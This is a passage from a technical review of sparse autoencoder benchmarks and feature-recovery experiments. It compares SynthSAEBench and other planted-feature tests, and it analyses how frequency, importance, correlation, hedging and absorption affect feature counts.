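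For each sample, the generator draws 25 random factors shared by all features. It gives each feature a differently weighted sum of these factors, then adds independent noise. The more similar two features' weights are, the more correlated the features are. This avoids the need for a full table of correlations, which would have 268 million entries.

The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees and leave the other 5,504 outside any tree. Each tree has one general feature at the top and three levels below it, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, at most one of a parent's four children can be active at a time, and a child activates more strongly when its parent does.

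These rules would make children fire less often than intended, so the generator compensates in advance. Suppose a parent fires with probability 0.2 and its child should fire with probability 0.05. The generator draws the child with probability 0.25, and switching it off whenever the parent is inactive brings the rate back to 0.05. A second correction accounts for competition between siblings. Both corrections are approximate because they assume siblings fire independently.

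### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs (L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five random seeds per setting. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features could have their own latent.

Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC (the mean cosine after one-to-one matching) and the highest F1, which measures whether latents fire at the right times. Their best F1 was about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed similarly to each other on reconstruction and recovery.

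For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained logistic regression probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from labelled examples to detect whether a given feature is active. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe and the encoder of an SAE latent both compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, so an SAE encoder could match the probes if training without labels produced the right weights. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the probe average includes each feature once, while several latents in an SAE may track the same feature.

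Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAE designs and their training are the bottleneck, since every feature in the benchmark is a linear direction. But the small dictionary must also account for part of the shortfall. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* constructs an ideal SAE for the same data, with the first 4,096 planted directions as its dictionary and their exact values as its latents. Its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction, but it leaves the activity of the other 12,288 features unexplained. A trained SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by tilting its latents towards some of those features, which lowers its recovery scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and consider it part of the problem to solve, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

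Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery, the opposite of Matryoshka SAEs. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Feature directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. With more overlap, the other designs reconstructed less of the variance, as one would expect from the extra interference, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more, while their MCC and F1 fell.

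This result arises because the design picks latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left over, whether that remainder comes from a real feature or from a poor earlier choice. In a low-dimensional space, some latent always fits the remainder fairly well. With 4,096 random directions and 25 choices, this procedure would reproduce more than half of a random vector in 256 dimensions but less than a fifth of one in 1,536. A more powerful encoder can therefore make the dictionary look better without bringing it closer to the features.

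The ranking can change with the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more from one firing to the next, MCC rose for every design and the old L1 SAE scored highest. F1 fell because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference.

Since reconstruction is a poor guide, researchers usually compare SAEs for language models on benchmark tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench to check whether benchmark scores rise with the MCC and F1. In one task, spurious correlation removal, the experimenter trains a deliberately biased classifier, switches off the latents associated with the bias, and measures how much of the bias disappears. With many latents switched off at once, SAEs that recover the planted features better tend to score worse. On a real model, some of these scores also fell as training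 progressed. A benchmark based on a much larger collection of classification tasks was the most reliable, but it still distinguished poorly between similar versions of one design.

### Why the two tests give different pictures

Features are much harder to read in the data of Korznikov and colleagues than in SynthSAEBench. Their data has 20 features active in 100 dimensions, so the interference on one readout is about 0.45 times a typical feature value. In SynthSAEBench, with 34 features active in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.21 times. The probes confirm that a linear readout can identify the common features in SynthSAEBench almost perfectly. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, a linear readout would mostly choose the wrong features even if it used the true directions.

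The rarest features are also more than 100 times rarer in the heavy-tailed data than in SynthSAEBench. In 200 million samples, a feature with the lowest firing probability would appear about 600 times in the heavy-tailed data, compared with about 100,000 times in SynthSAEBench.

The scores also have different denominators. An SAE that learned the 4,096 most common features of SynthSAEBench exactly and nothing else would have an MCC of 1 but a recovery rate of 25 per cent by the rule Korznikov and colleagues use.

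Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, which removes the difference in data. They measured recovery by the mean best cosine.

| SAE, 20 latents active | Explained variance | Mean best cosine |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

They present these results as confirmation of their findings, and TopK again comes first, this time on data with correlations and a hierarchy. That counts against their suggestion that its advantage is an artefact of a very simple set-up. But the four SAEs rank in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, so in this comparison the SAE with the best reconstruction also recovered the most.

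Matryoshka comes last here, although it had the best recovery when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the same benchmark. The most likely reason is a difference in training. They used an auxiliary loss for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Many Matryoshka latents stopped firing at low L0, so they developed a special version of the loss for it, which improved recovery, most of all at low L0. They also tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data. Their study therefore supports the suspicion that the near-total failures in the first test depend partly on how Korznikov and colleagues trained the SAEs. It does not show whether TopK is better, because it does not include plain TopK.

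Dictionary size may also contribute. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 nearly perpendicular features, the mean best cosine over all the features could hardly exceed 0.5, but TopK scored 0.825 with 100 active latents. Korznikov and colleagues must have either averaged over the latents instead of the features or used more latents than the benchmark recommends. If they used more, their scores also reflect rarer features that the smaller SAEs had no room for.

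### A training method with a recovery guarantee

None of the designs in these two tests comes with a general proof that it will find the planted features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no sparsity penalty and proves that it recovers the features under stated conditions. The method sets a target for how often each latent should fire and periodically checks how often it has fired. It lowers the bias of latents that fire too often, so that they need a stronger input to fire, and raises the bias of those that hardly fire at all.

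In controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues found that latents reliably learn features whose frequency matches the latents' own activation frequency, an effect they call neuron resonance. The practical version of the method therefore divides the latents into groups and halves the target frequency from each group to the next, to cover both common and rare features.

The theorem applies to a simpler version with a single target frequency. If its conditions hold, then with high probability every feature has a latent whose cosine with it approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Training takes a fixed number of steps. Chen and colleagues assume the following:

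- **Few active features.** The number of features active on one input stays bounded as the total number n grows, and their values are never negative.
- **Little co-occurrence.** For any two features, the share of one feature's appearances in which the other is also present is far below 1/√n.
- **Balance.** All features appear about equally often, up to logarithmic factors, and each is strong enough in a reasonable share of its appearances.
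- **Random directions.** Every coordinate of every feature direction is an independent Gaussian number.
- **Independent latents.** The SAE's output is so small during training that latents do not affect one another, and only their weights change.
- **A suitable bias and enough latents.** The fixed bias has to lie in a certain range, and the SAE has to be wide enough for some latent to start out close to each feature.

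The last condition requires a very large SAE. If s equally strong features are active on each input and the target frequency is p, an SAE for n features needs roughly n(1/p)ˢ latents. With three active features and a target of 0.01, that is a million latents per feature. In their simulations, Chen and colleagues needed fewer than three per feature. They attribute the difference to the estimate's assumption that latents are independent. In ordinary training, a latent that has learned a feature removes it from the remaining error, which discourages other latents from learning it.

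The co-occurrence condition agreed better with the simulations. With 256 features in 48 dimensions and three active at a time, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6 per cent. Matches were judged by a strict cosine threshold of 0.946. In another simulation, half of the features were rarer than the rest. The single-target version missed many of the rare features once they appeared less than 30 per cent as often as the common ones. The grouped version still recovered a fair share of them when they appeared less than 10 per cent as often.

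The theorem gives no practical guarantee for the larger planted tests. With 20 equally strong features active, as in the easier setting of Korznikov and colleagues, the width formula requires about 10⁴⁰ latents per feature at a target of 0.01. Their heavy-tailed setting violates the balance condition because firing rates differ by a factor of about 20,000. SynthSAEBench violates the co-occurrence condition because a parent is present whenever its child fires. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work on this data. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features in the easier setting without this guarantee.

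### Recovery by generator, method and matching rule

The rows below use different measures of recovery. Percentages are the share of features that passed a cosine threshold. Decimals are averages, taken over latents for F1 and over either latents or features for the mean best cosine. Bal's percentages also exclude features that the trained network dropped. Korznikov and colleagues state their threshold of 0.8 only for the BatchTopK SAE with equal firing rates, so applying it to their other percentages in the table is an assumption.

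| Generator | SAE | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network that keeps 22 features in 8 dimensions (Bal) | TopK, k = 4 | Best cosine of at least 0.9, ignoring sign | 100% |
| Same | TopK, k = 13 | Same | 11% |
| 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, equal firing rates (Korznikov and colleagues) | TopK | Best cosine above 0.8 | 99.9% |
| Same | BatchTopK | Same | 0.1% |
| Same, heavy-tailed firing rates | TopK | Same | 43% |
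| Same | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Same | 7–9% |
| SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) | Matryoshka, best L0 | Mean F1 of latents | about 0.88 |
| SynthSAEBench (Korznikov and colleagues) | TopK, k = 20 | Mean best cosine | 0.64 |
| Same | Matryoshka, k = 20 | Same | 0.31 |

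## Features of unequal importance and frequency

In many of the planted tests so far, every feature fired equally often and equally strongly. Features can differ in three ways, and each affects an estimate differently.

- **Importance** is the weight Iᵢ on a feature's error in the toy network's loss. It has no effect on the input data, and sampled activations have no importance at all because no network produced them.
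- **Frequency** is the probability pᵢ that the feature is active.
- **Magnitude** is the size of its value v when it is active.

Dropping a rare feature raises the toy network's loss by about Iᵢ × pᵢ × E[v²], where E[v²] is the feature's average squared value when active. The SAE's loss has no importance weights, so missing a feature with a unit-length direction raises it by roughly pᵢ × E[v²]. The feature's share in the entropy count is proportional to pᵢ × E[v], which leaves out importance and doesn't square the value. A feature that greatly affects the network's loss can therefore have very little effect on the count.

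### Importance and dropped features

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of importance in networks with two features and one dimension. They fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10, and varied the probability that a feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks for each combination and discarded the one with the highest loss. The networks either dropped the extra feature, stored it in superposition opposite the first, or dropped the first feature and used the dimension for the extra one alone.

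Comparing losses gives the approximate boundaries between these outcomes. Let r be the importance of the extra feature and let active values be uniform between 0 and 1. If the network drops the extra feature and outputs its mean instead, the loss is r(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active, and each output is then off by the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, so the loss is (1 + r)p²/6. Sharing is better than dropping the extra feature if r is above p/(2 − 2.5p), and better than dropping the first if r is below (2 − 2.5p)/p.

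At p = 0.3, the network should keep both features if r is between 0.24 and 4.2. At p = 0.05, the range is 0.027 to 37.5, so sparse features can differ greatly in importance and still share a dimension. The best arrangement changes abruptly at either end of the range, so a small change in importance can change the number of represented features by one.

With three features and two dimensions, importance also affects which features share a dimension. The network can keep all three by pairing the extra feature with one of the others, or by pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension. In larger networks, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition began among the less important features and reached the most important ones only as sparsity increased.

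Bal's network dropped the 10 least important of its 32 features. These make up almost a third of the planted features but only about 7 per cent of the total importance. The correct count for an estimator to return is therefore 22 for the network and 32 for the generator. A method that uses only the activations can't be expected to find the dropped features, because their directions have almost no length. Scored against all 32 planted features, even a perfect dictionary for the network would recover only 69 per cent.

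In the toy networks that Bereska and colleagues used to validate the entropy count, features varied widely in importance but were equally active in the data. Unequal importance therefore lowers the count only if the network drops the less important features or shortens their directions.

### Frequency and slow learning

A feature's frequency also affects how the network arranges feature directions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, and the directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two antipodal pairs.

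An SAE also learns rare features more slowly, even if the network represents them perfectly. Suppose a latent fires exactly when its feature does and with the right value v, but its decoder column d still differs from the true direction w. On an input that contains the feature, the gradient of the squared error with respect to d is 2v²(d − w). On every other input it is zero. If the feature is present with probability p, the average gradient is 2p × E[v²] × (d − w), so each training step closes a fraction of the gap proportional to p. A feature that fires on one input in 10,000 therefore needs about 1,000 times as many steps as one that fires on one input in ten.

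*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a whole dictionary. With the latents' activity held fixed, the ratio of the time ordinary gradient descent takes in its slowest direction to the time it takes in its fastest is at least the ratio of the highest firing probability to the lowest. In the heavy-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues, the ratio of firing probabilities is about 20,000. Most SAEs train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients. Under simplifying assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues show that Adam reduces the lower bound for power-law frequencies to its square root, which would still be about 140 for a ratio of 20,000.

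This argument implies that an SAE eventually learns rare features, but late. Assigning latents to rare features also reduces the loss only slightly, because they account for so few of the firings in heavy-tailed data. A different update rule should help if slow learning is the main obstacle, but much less if the SAE has too few latents.

Vafaii and colleagues tested their method, BeFOND, on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, one for every planted feature. BeFOND has no encoder and instead adjusts the latents repeatedly for each input. It also multiplies the decoder's gradient by an inverse matrix that, under the conditions of their theorem, cancels the effect of feature frequency. On the rarest quarter of the features, it had a higher average F1 than all the SAEs they compared it with.

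A comparison of update rules gives more direct evidence on the gradient argument. After 1,000 updates, BeFOND had an MCC of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.28 on the rare features. Two versions that learned the decoder with ordinary gradients scored lower on both measures even after 100,000 updates, although one used the same kind of inference as BeFOND. The rarest feature would have appeared only about 1,000 times in BeFOND's first 1,000 updates, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the other two versions' poor results. But the researchers tuned each version separately, so the versions also differed in learning rate and other settings.

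### Recovery as frequencies become less equal

*Beyond SAEs* isolates the effect of frequency better, because its planted test varies the imbalance while keeping the average number of active features at 60. A feature's frequency follows 1/rank^β, so all features are equally common at β = 0, and the imbalance grows with β. Each SAE trains for five passes over one million 768-dimensional samples. The table gives the mean cosine after one-to-one matching for SAEs with as many latents as features.

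| Planted features | SAE | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 12,288 | ReLU | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 12,288 | TopK | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

With 3,072 features, the ReLU SAE, which uses an L1 penalty, and the TopK SAE both recover nearly all the features when frequencies are equal. Both get worse as the imbalance grows, but the ReLU SAE declines far more. With 12,288 features, the TopK SAE improves as the imbalance grows. Its score is barely above the chance level of about 0.14 when frequencies are equal and doubles at β = 1.

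The likely reason is that imbalance makes the common features easier to learn and the rare ones harder. When the SAE can find almost no features at equal frequencies, imbalance helps it find the common ones, and it has almost no rare ones to lose. A mean of 0.36 would fit a dictionary that contained about a quarter of the features exactly and matched the rest by chance, but confirming this would take a breakdown of recovery by frequency.

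Improving the latent values without changing the dictionary helped only slightly. When the researchers froze the TopK dictionary for 3,072 features at β = 1 and optimised the latent values separately for each sample, the correlation between the latents and the true feature values rose from 0.58 to 0.65. But when they optimised the values for each sample throughout training, and discouraged latents that fire together from pointing in similar directions, they recovered nearly all the features in all 16 combinations of size and imbalance. One million samples therefore contained enough information about the rare features, but the standard SAEs did not extract it.

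### Frequency and magnitude together

A rare feature can still contribute a lot to the reconstruction if it is strong. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest latent values across a batch, can therefore keep rare, strong features at the expense of weaker ones that fire more consistently. To test this, they planted 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, divided equally into four groups, one for each combination of frequency (2 or 20 per cent of samples) and typical magnitude (0.2 or 1).

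The table compares what one feature from each group contributes to total activation and to the variance of the data. The figures follow from the frequencies and magnitudes, and are scaled so that the rare, weak group equals 1.

| Group | Total activation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 50 | 250 |
| Common and weak | 10 | 10 |
| Rare and strong | 5 | 25 |
| Rare and weak | 1 | 1 |

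The entropy count and the SAE's loss rank the two middle groups in opposite orders. A common, weak feature has twice the share of a rare, strong one in the entropy count, but missing the rare, strong one adds 2.5 times as much to the loss. Training can therefore favour features that count less in the estimate. Even if an SAE recovered all 1,024 features, its effective count would be only about 545.

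Oozeer and colleagues report that their BatchTopK SAE explained about 99 per cent of the variance, but they do not report which groups it recovered. They postponed that comparison because their own method did not yet train reliably on this data. The feature values are also negative as often as positive, so an SAE whose latents cannot be negative would need two latents for each feature, which would complicate the result.

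### The effective count when nothing is missing

An SAE's entropy count falls below the planted count when usage is unequal, as in the earlier example of 1,000 word-like features, even if the SAE has exactly one latent for each feature, with the right direction and values. Two more examples, calculated here from the entropy formula rather than taken from published experiments, show how far the count falls.

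In the first example, 20 features have shares of total activation proportional to 0.7ⁱ, with i running from 0 to 19. The shares are almost exactly 0.3 × 0.7ⁱ, or 0.30, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, and the five most-used features have 83 per cent of the activation. The entropy is −ln 0.3 minus ln 0.7 times the average value of i, weighted by share. That average is 2.32, so

H = 1.203 + 2.32 × 0.357 = 2.03

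and the effective count is e^2.03, or about 7.6. In a layer of 5 units, ψ would be 1.5 instead of 4.

The second example uses the frequencies from Korznikov and colleagues' heavy-tailed data. It has 3,200 features of equal magnitude, and their firing probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2.

1. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probability is L = 4.3 × ln 10 = 9.90.
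2. The mean probability is very close to the highest one divided by L, which is 0.0631/9.90 = 0.0064.
3. The average of ln p, taken over firings rather than over features, is very close to the logarithm of the highest probability minus 1.
4. The entropy is the logarithm of (3,200 × the mean probability) minus the average in step 3. The highest probability cancels, which leaves H = ln 3,200 − ln L + 1.
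5. The effective count is therefore 3,200 × e/L = 3,200 × 2.718/9.90, or about 880.

Other Hill numbers give different answers for the same perfect dictionaries.

| | 20 features, shares proportional to 0.7ⁱ | 3,200 features, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (plain count) | 20 | 3,200 |
| Order 1 (entropy) | 7.6 | 880 |
| Order 2 (participation ratio) | 5.7 | 650 |

Only order 0 returns the planted count, and in a real SAE stray latents would inflate it.

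The entropy count also changes little when the SAE misses the rare features. If a dictionary contained only the most common 43 per cent of the 3,200 features and no other latents, its effective count would be about 815. The SAE would have missed 1,824 features, but the count would have dropped by only 7 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the layer of Pythia-70M in which Bereska and colleagues found 21,000 active latents but an effective count of 5,600. The effective count is about 0.27 times the number of active latents, roughly the same ratio as 880 to 3,200. Perfectly recovered features with a similar spread of frequencies would produce the same gap, so the gap is not evidence that the rarer latents are artefacts.

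### When a count should discount rare features

Bereska and colleagues deliberately give rare features less weight than common ones and weak features less weight than strong ones. They describe the result as effective degrees of freedom rather than a count of features, and by that standard 7.6 is correct for the first example. A threshold would be worse in one respect, because it would count a feature just above it in full and ignore one just below it.

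An effective count is useful for studying how a layer's activity is distributed, for example whether a few features account for most of the activation or whether activity became more concentrated during training. For these purposes, a feature that fires on one input in a million should hardly affect the count.

A count that weights features by frequency does not suit questions about how many features a layer represents, how wide a dictionary should be, or whether the layer is in superposition, because a rare feature takes up a direction and a latent just as a common one does. Rarity is also a poor proxy for unimportance. If one feature in the toy network is 100 times rarer than another but 100 times as important, dropping either would raise the loss by about the same amount, yet the rare feature gets a hundredth of the other's share in the count.

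The effective count also depends on the inputs used to measure it. With the same weights, a network that represents 20 features equally well has an effective count of 20 on inputs that use them equally and 7.6 on inputs that use feature i in proportion to 0.7ⁱ. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and advise using inputs that reflect the training data. An experimenter comparing two networks can check for it by running both on the same inputs and reporting both the count and how often each latent fires.

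## Correlated and hierarchical features

In most planted tests so far, features fired independently of one another. Features in text and images rarely do. For example, fur tends to appear with ears, and every comma is a punctuation mark. Correlation changes how a network arranges its features, so it can change the correct count before anyone trains an SAE. It can also lead SAEs to learn directions that differ from the planted ones.

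### How correlation changes the network

Elhage and colleagues linked the features of their toy networks in two ways. In a correlated set, a single random draw determined whether all the features were zero or all were active, although each active feature had its own value. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

When there was enough room, the networks stored correlated features at right angles. With less room, they placed these features side by side, so that any interference was positive. With less room still, they merged a correlated pair into a single direction that carried their sum. Anti-correlated features tended to form antipodal pairs.

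Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were sparse, their directions formed a hexagon with partners next to each other. As the features became denser, the pairs gradually collapsed, until the network did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

The number of features left after a collapse depends on the required accuracy. Suppose two features are active together with probability p, have independent values between 0 and 1, and share a direction that carries their sum. The best guess for each is half the sum, and its mean squared error when they are active is 1/24. The R² of each feature is then

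R² = 1 − 1/(8 − 6p)

or 0.87 at p = 0.05. If the required R² is 0.85, the network represents both features, and if it is 0.9, it represents neither. The weight-based measures disagree too. Each direction has a squared length of 1/2, so the total squared weight counts one feature, while the participation ratio counts two.

Prieto and colleagues show that interference between correlated features can help the network. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, a positive overlap between their directions lets each help reconstruct the other. When the correlations are strong enough, a linear decoder can recover far more features than there are dimensions, which is impossible for uncorrelated features.

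For example, let φ be the time of year as an angle, and give each month i the value 1 + cos(φ − 30°·i). Cos φ and sin φ determine all 12 values, so a layer with two dimensions and a linear decoder can recover every month exactly, which is six features per dimension. But the total squared weight of the best linear solution equals the width, so this measure gives one feature per dimension. The dimensionality Dᵢ of each month is 1/6, which for uncorrelated features would mean that a linear readout recovers only a sixth of the variance.

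Trained networks use both strategies. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 12 features with this kind of circular correlation. Below six dimensions, the networks arranged the features in a circle. From six to ten dimensions they used antipodal pairs, and at 12 each feature had its own dimension. In the network trained on 10,000 Wikipedia words, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although none of their directions was perpendicular to the rest. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, they found 522 words that a linear decoder could read and another 4,073 that needed a nonlinear one. They also found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the linear strategy because that strategy needs a smaller total squared weight.

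Correlation makes it harder to decide whether the network represents a feature. The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 on real text, but close to zero when each word was the only one active, so an experimenter who tested features one at a time would miss them. An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake, because if two features always have the same value, a decoder can read both perfectly from a network that has dropped one of them. A high R² is evidence that the network stores a feature only if it exceeds the R² expected from the other stored features alone.

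Correlation also makes separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in ten networks for each type of input. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation of these angles between networks was 0.18 when inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when all were correlated. Researchers therefore can't rely on random differences between networks to reveal which features share dimensions. Shi and colleagues say that a geometric arrangement needs to be interpreted together with the training objective and the feature distribution.

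### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

An SAE with fewer latents than features has to leave some out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that correlation between features prevents the SAE from representing the others cleanly. They planted two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with a single latent.

When the features fired independently, the SAE's latent learned the more common one correctly. The decoder bias, a constant added to every reconstruction, included the other feature at its average value. Chanin and colleagues then made the second feature (the child) fire in a fifth of the cases where the first (the parent) did, and never without it. The latent became a mixture of the two, which they call hedging. Its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent.

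A short calculation explains it. Let the parent appear alone with probability p₁₀ and with the child with probability p₁₁, and let the latent use the same unit-length direction for encoding and decoding. If this direction leans from the parent towards the child by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

For small angles, leaning adds error proportional to θ² and removes error proportional to θ, so some mixing always reduces the total error. The error is lowest when tan 2θ = 2p₁₁/p₁₀. For the probabilities in the experiment, the predicted ratio of the two cosines is 0.24, close to the measured ratio of one quarter.

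The table applies the formula to two cases for which Chanin and colleagues plot the loss.

| | Parent alone 0.3, both 0.1 | Parent alone 0.1, both 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Error if the latent matches the parent exactly | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| Error of the best mixture | 0.070 | 0.046 |
| Cosine of the best mixture with the parent | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Cosine of the best mixture with the child | 0.29 | 0.65 |

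The parent would count as recovered in the left-hand case at a matching threshold of 0.9, but not in the right-hand case even at 0.8.

Hedging also occurs when features are correlated without a strict hierarchy. When the second feature was more likely to fire with the first, the single latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less likely to fire with the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, and a stronger penalty did not prevent this. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly in both cases, so the mixing was caused by having one latent too few.

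Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in language models, where they could not compare latents with known features. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would explain. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging decreased as the SAEs got wider but remained at 65,536 latents.

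### Absorption

Giving every feature its own latent prevents hedging but allows a different error when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and trained an L1 SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four.

The researchers then made one feature (the child, active on 5 per cent of inputs) fire only when another (the parent, active on 25 per cent) fired. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction but stopped firing whenever the child was present. The child's latent learned a decoder direction that combined the two features, so it also reconstructed the parent. The remaining two latents stayed correct. Similarly, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent for words that start with S doesn't fire on "short", because a latent for "short"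 carries that information instead.

Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly, but absorption has a lower L1 penalty. The table gives the latent values when all decoder columns have unit length. As in the earlier merging example, a latent midway between the two features needs a value of √2.

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 0 |
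| Parent and child (5% of inputs) | parent 1, child 1 | parent 0, child √2 |
| Average sum of latent values | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the parent the child's latent absorbs. The average sum of latent values is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, which falls steadily as absorption increases. In their proof, the child's decoder column can grow longer than 1, which by itself makes latent values smaller. If the column is kept at unit length, the average sum is p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀, which also falls steadily, so the conclusion still holds. But they compare only solutions of this form, so the proof doesn't establish which dictionary is best overall.

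The two kinds of recovery score are misleading on different features here. The parent's latent matches the parent's direction perfectly, although it misses a fifth of the parent's appearances. The child's latent has a perfect F1 because it fires exactly when the child is present, but its cosine with the child is only 0.71, so most thresholds would count the child as missed.

Absorption still occurs under less idealised conditions, but it is weaker. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 on a typical input that also contained the child. When 5 per cent of the child's appearances were without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both.

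A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed the parent feature. In that test, an average of 2.14 of the 12 features were active, but the SAE could use only two latents per input. Absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.9, which is within the limit. The result may therefore be partly due to setting L0 too low, which can cause mixing by itself.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different outcome, in which one latent replaces a whole family of features. In their model, each child's direction is a shared parent direction plus its own perpendicular part of length α. If k children are active, separate latents reconstruct the input exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is the price of each active latent. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. It is cheaper when

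λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 when two children are active and 0.31 when five are. When only one is active, merging is never beneficial.

Zhang and colleagues found that the formula predicted the transition to within 15 per cent in all 30 planted settings. However, that check compared the two strategies by calculation, without training an SAE, so it mainly confirms the arithmetic. Trained TopK SAEs switched strategies close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's individual parts.

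### Composed features

SAEs can also combine features that have no hierarchy. If every input contains one colour and one shape, a single latent for "red triangle" replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that such a latent can give the same reconstruction at a lower L0.

The forum post on composed features mentioned earlier tested this in a toy network with two dimensions. The data had two pairs of features, x₁ and x₂, and y₁ and y₂, with exactly one feature from each pair active on every input. The network stored each pair as opposite directions along its own axis. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to combinations such as x₂ with y₁. They learned these diagonals even more cleanly when the values of the two active features were independent.

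The L1 penalty explains both results. When the active features have equal values, one diagonal latent again incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones. If their values x and y are independent, the SAE needs two diagonal latents, whose values add up to √2 times the larger of x and y. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this sum averages 0.94, compared with 1 for the planted directions, so the diagonals still have a slightly lower penalty.

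The diagonal dictionary's advantage should disappear if features often appear alone, because it then needs two latents to represent one feature. With four latents, the planted directions have the lower calculated penalty once more than about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. When 75 per cent did, more SAEs found the planted features, but still not reliably, which suggests that training failed to reach the best solution. A commenter had made a similar observation about the first experiment, where few SAEs found the exact diagonals even though these had the lowest loss.

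Other commenters disputed whether learning diagonals was a failure. When the two values are always equal, the data contain only four directions, all diagonal. The post's lead author agreed that the intended features were not the true ones in that dataset. Commenters also pointed out that two dimensions is an extreme case, and that the Conjecture experiments had recovered hundreds of planted features in a larger space. But those experiments did not cover features that fire together.

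### Whether the count rises or falls

None of these experiments reported a superposition measure, so their effect on a feature count has to be inferred. The table shows estimates from applying the entropy formula to small dictionaries that contain only the features in question. These estimates assume that all active features have the value 1, decoder columns have unit length, and alternatives such as the colours are equally common.

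| | Planted features | Latents | Effective count, planted | Effective count, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging, child in 20% of the parent's appearances | 2 | 1 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Absorption, child in 20% of the parent's appearances | 2 | 2 | 1.57 | 1.78 |
| Absorption, child in 80% of the parent's appearances | 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.53 |
| Parent replaced by three children, exactly one always present | 4 | 3 | 3.46 | 3 |
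| Two colours and two shapes, composed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
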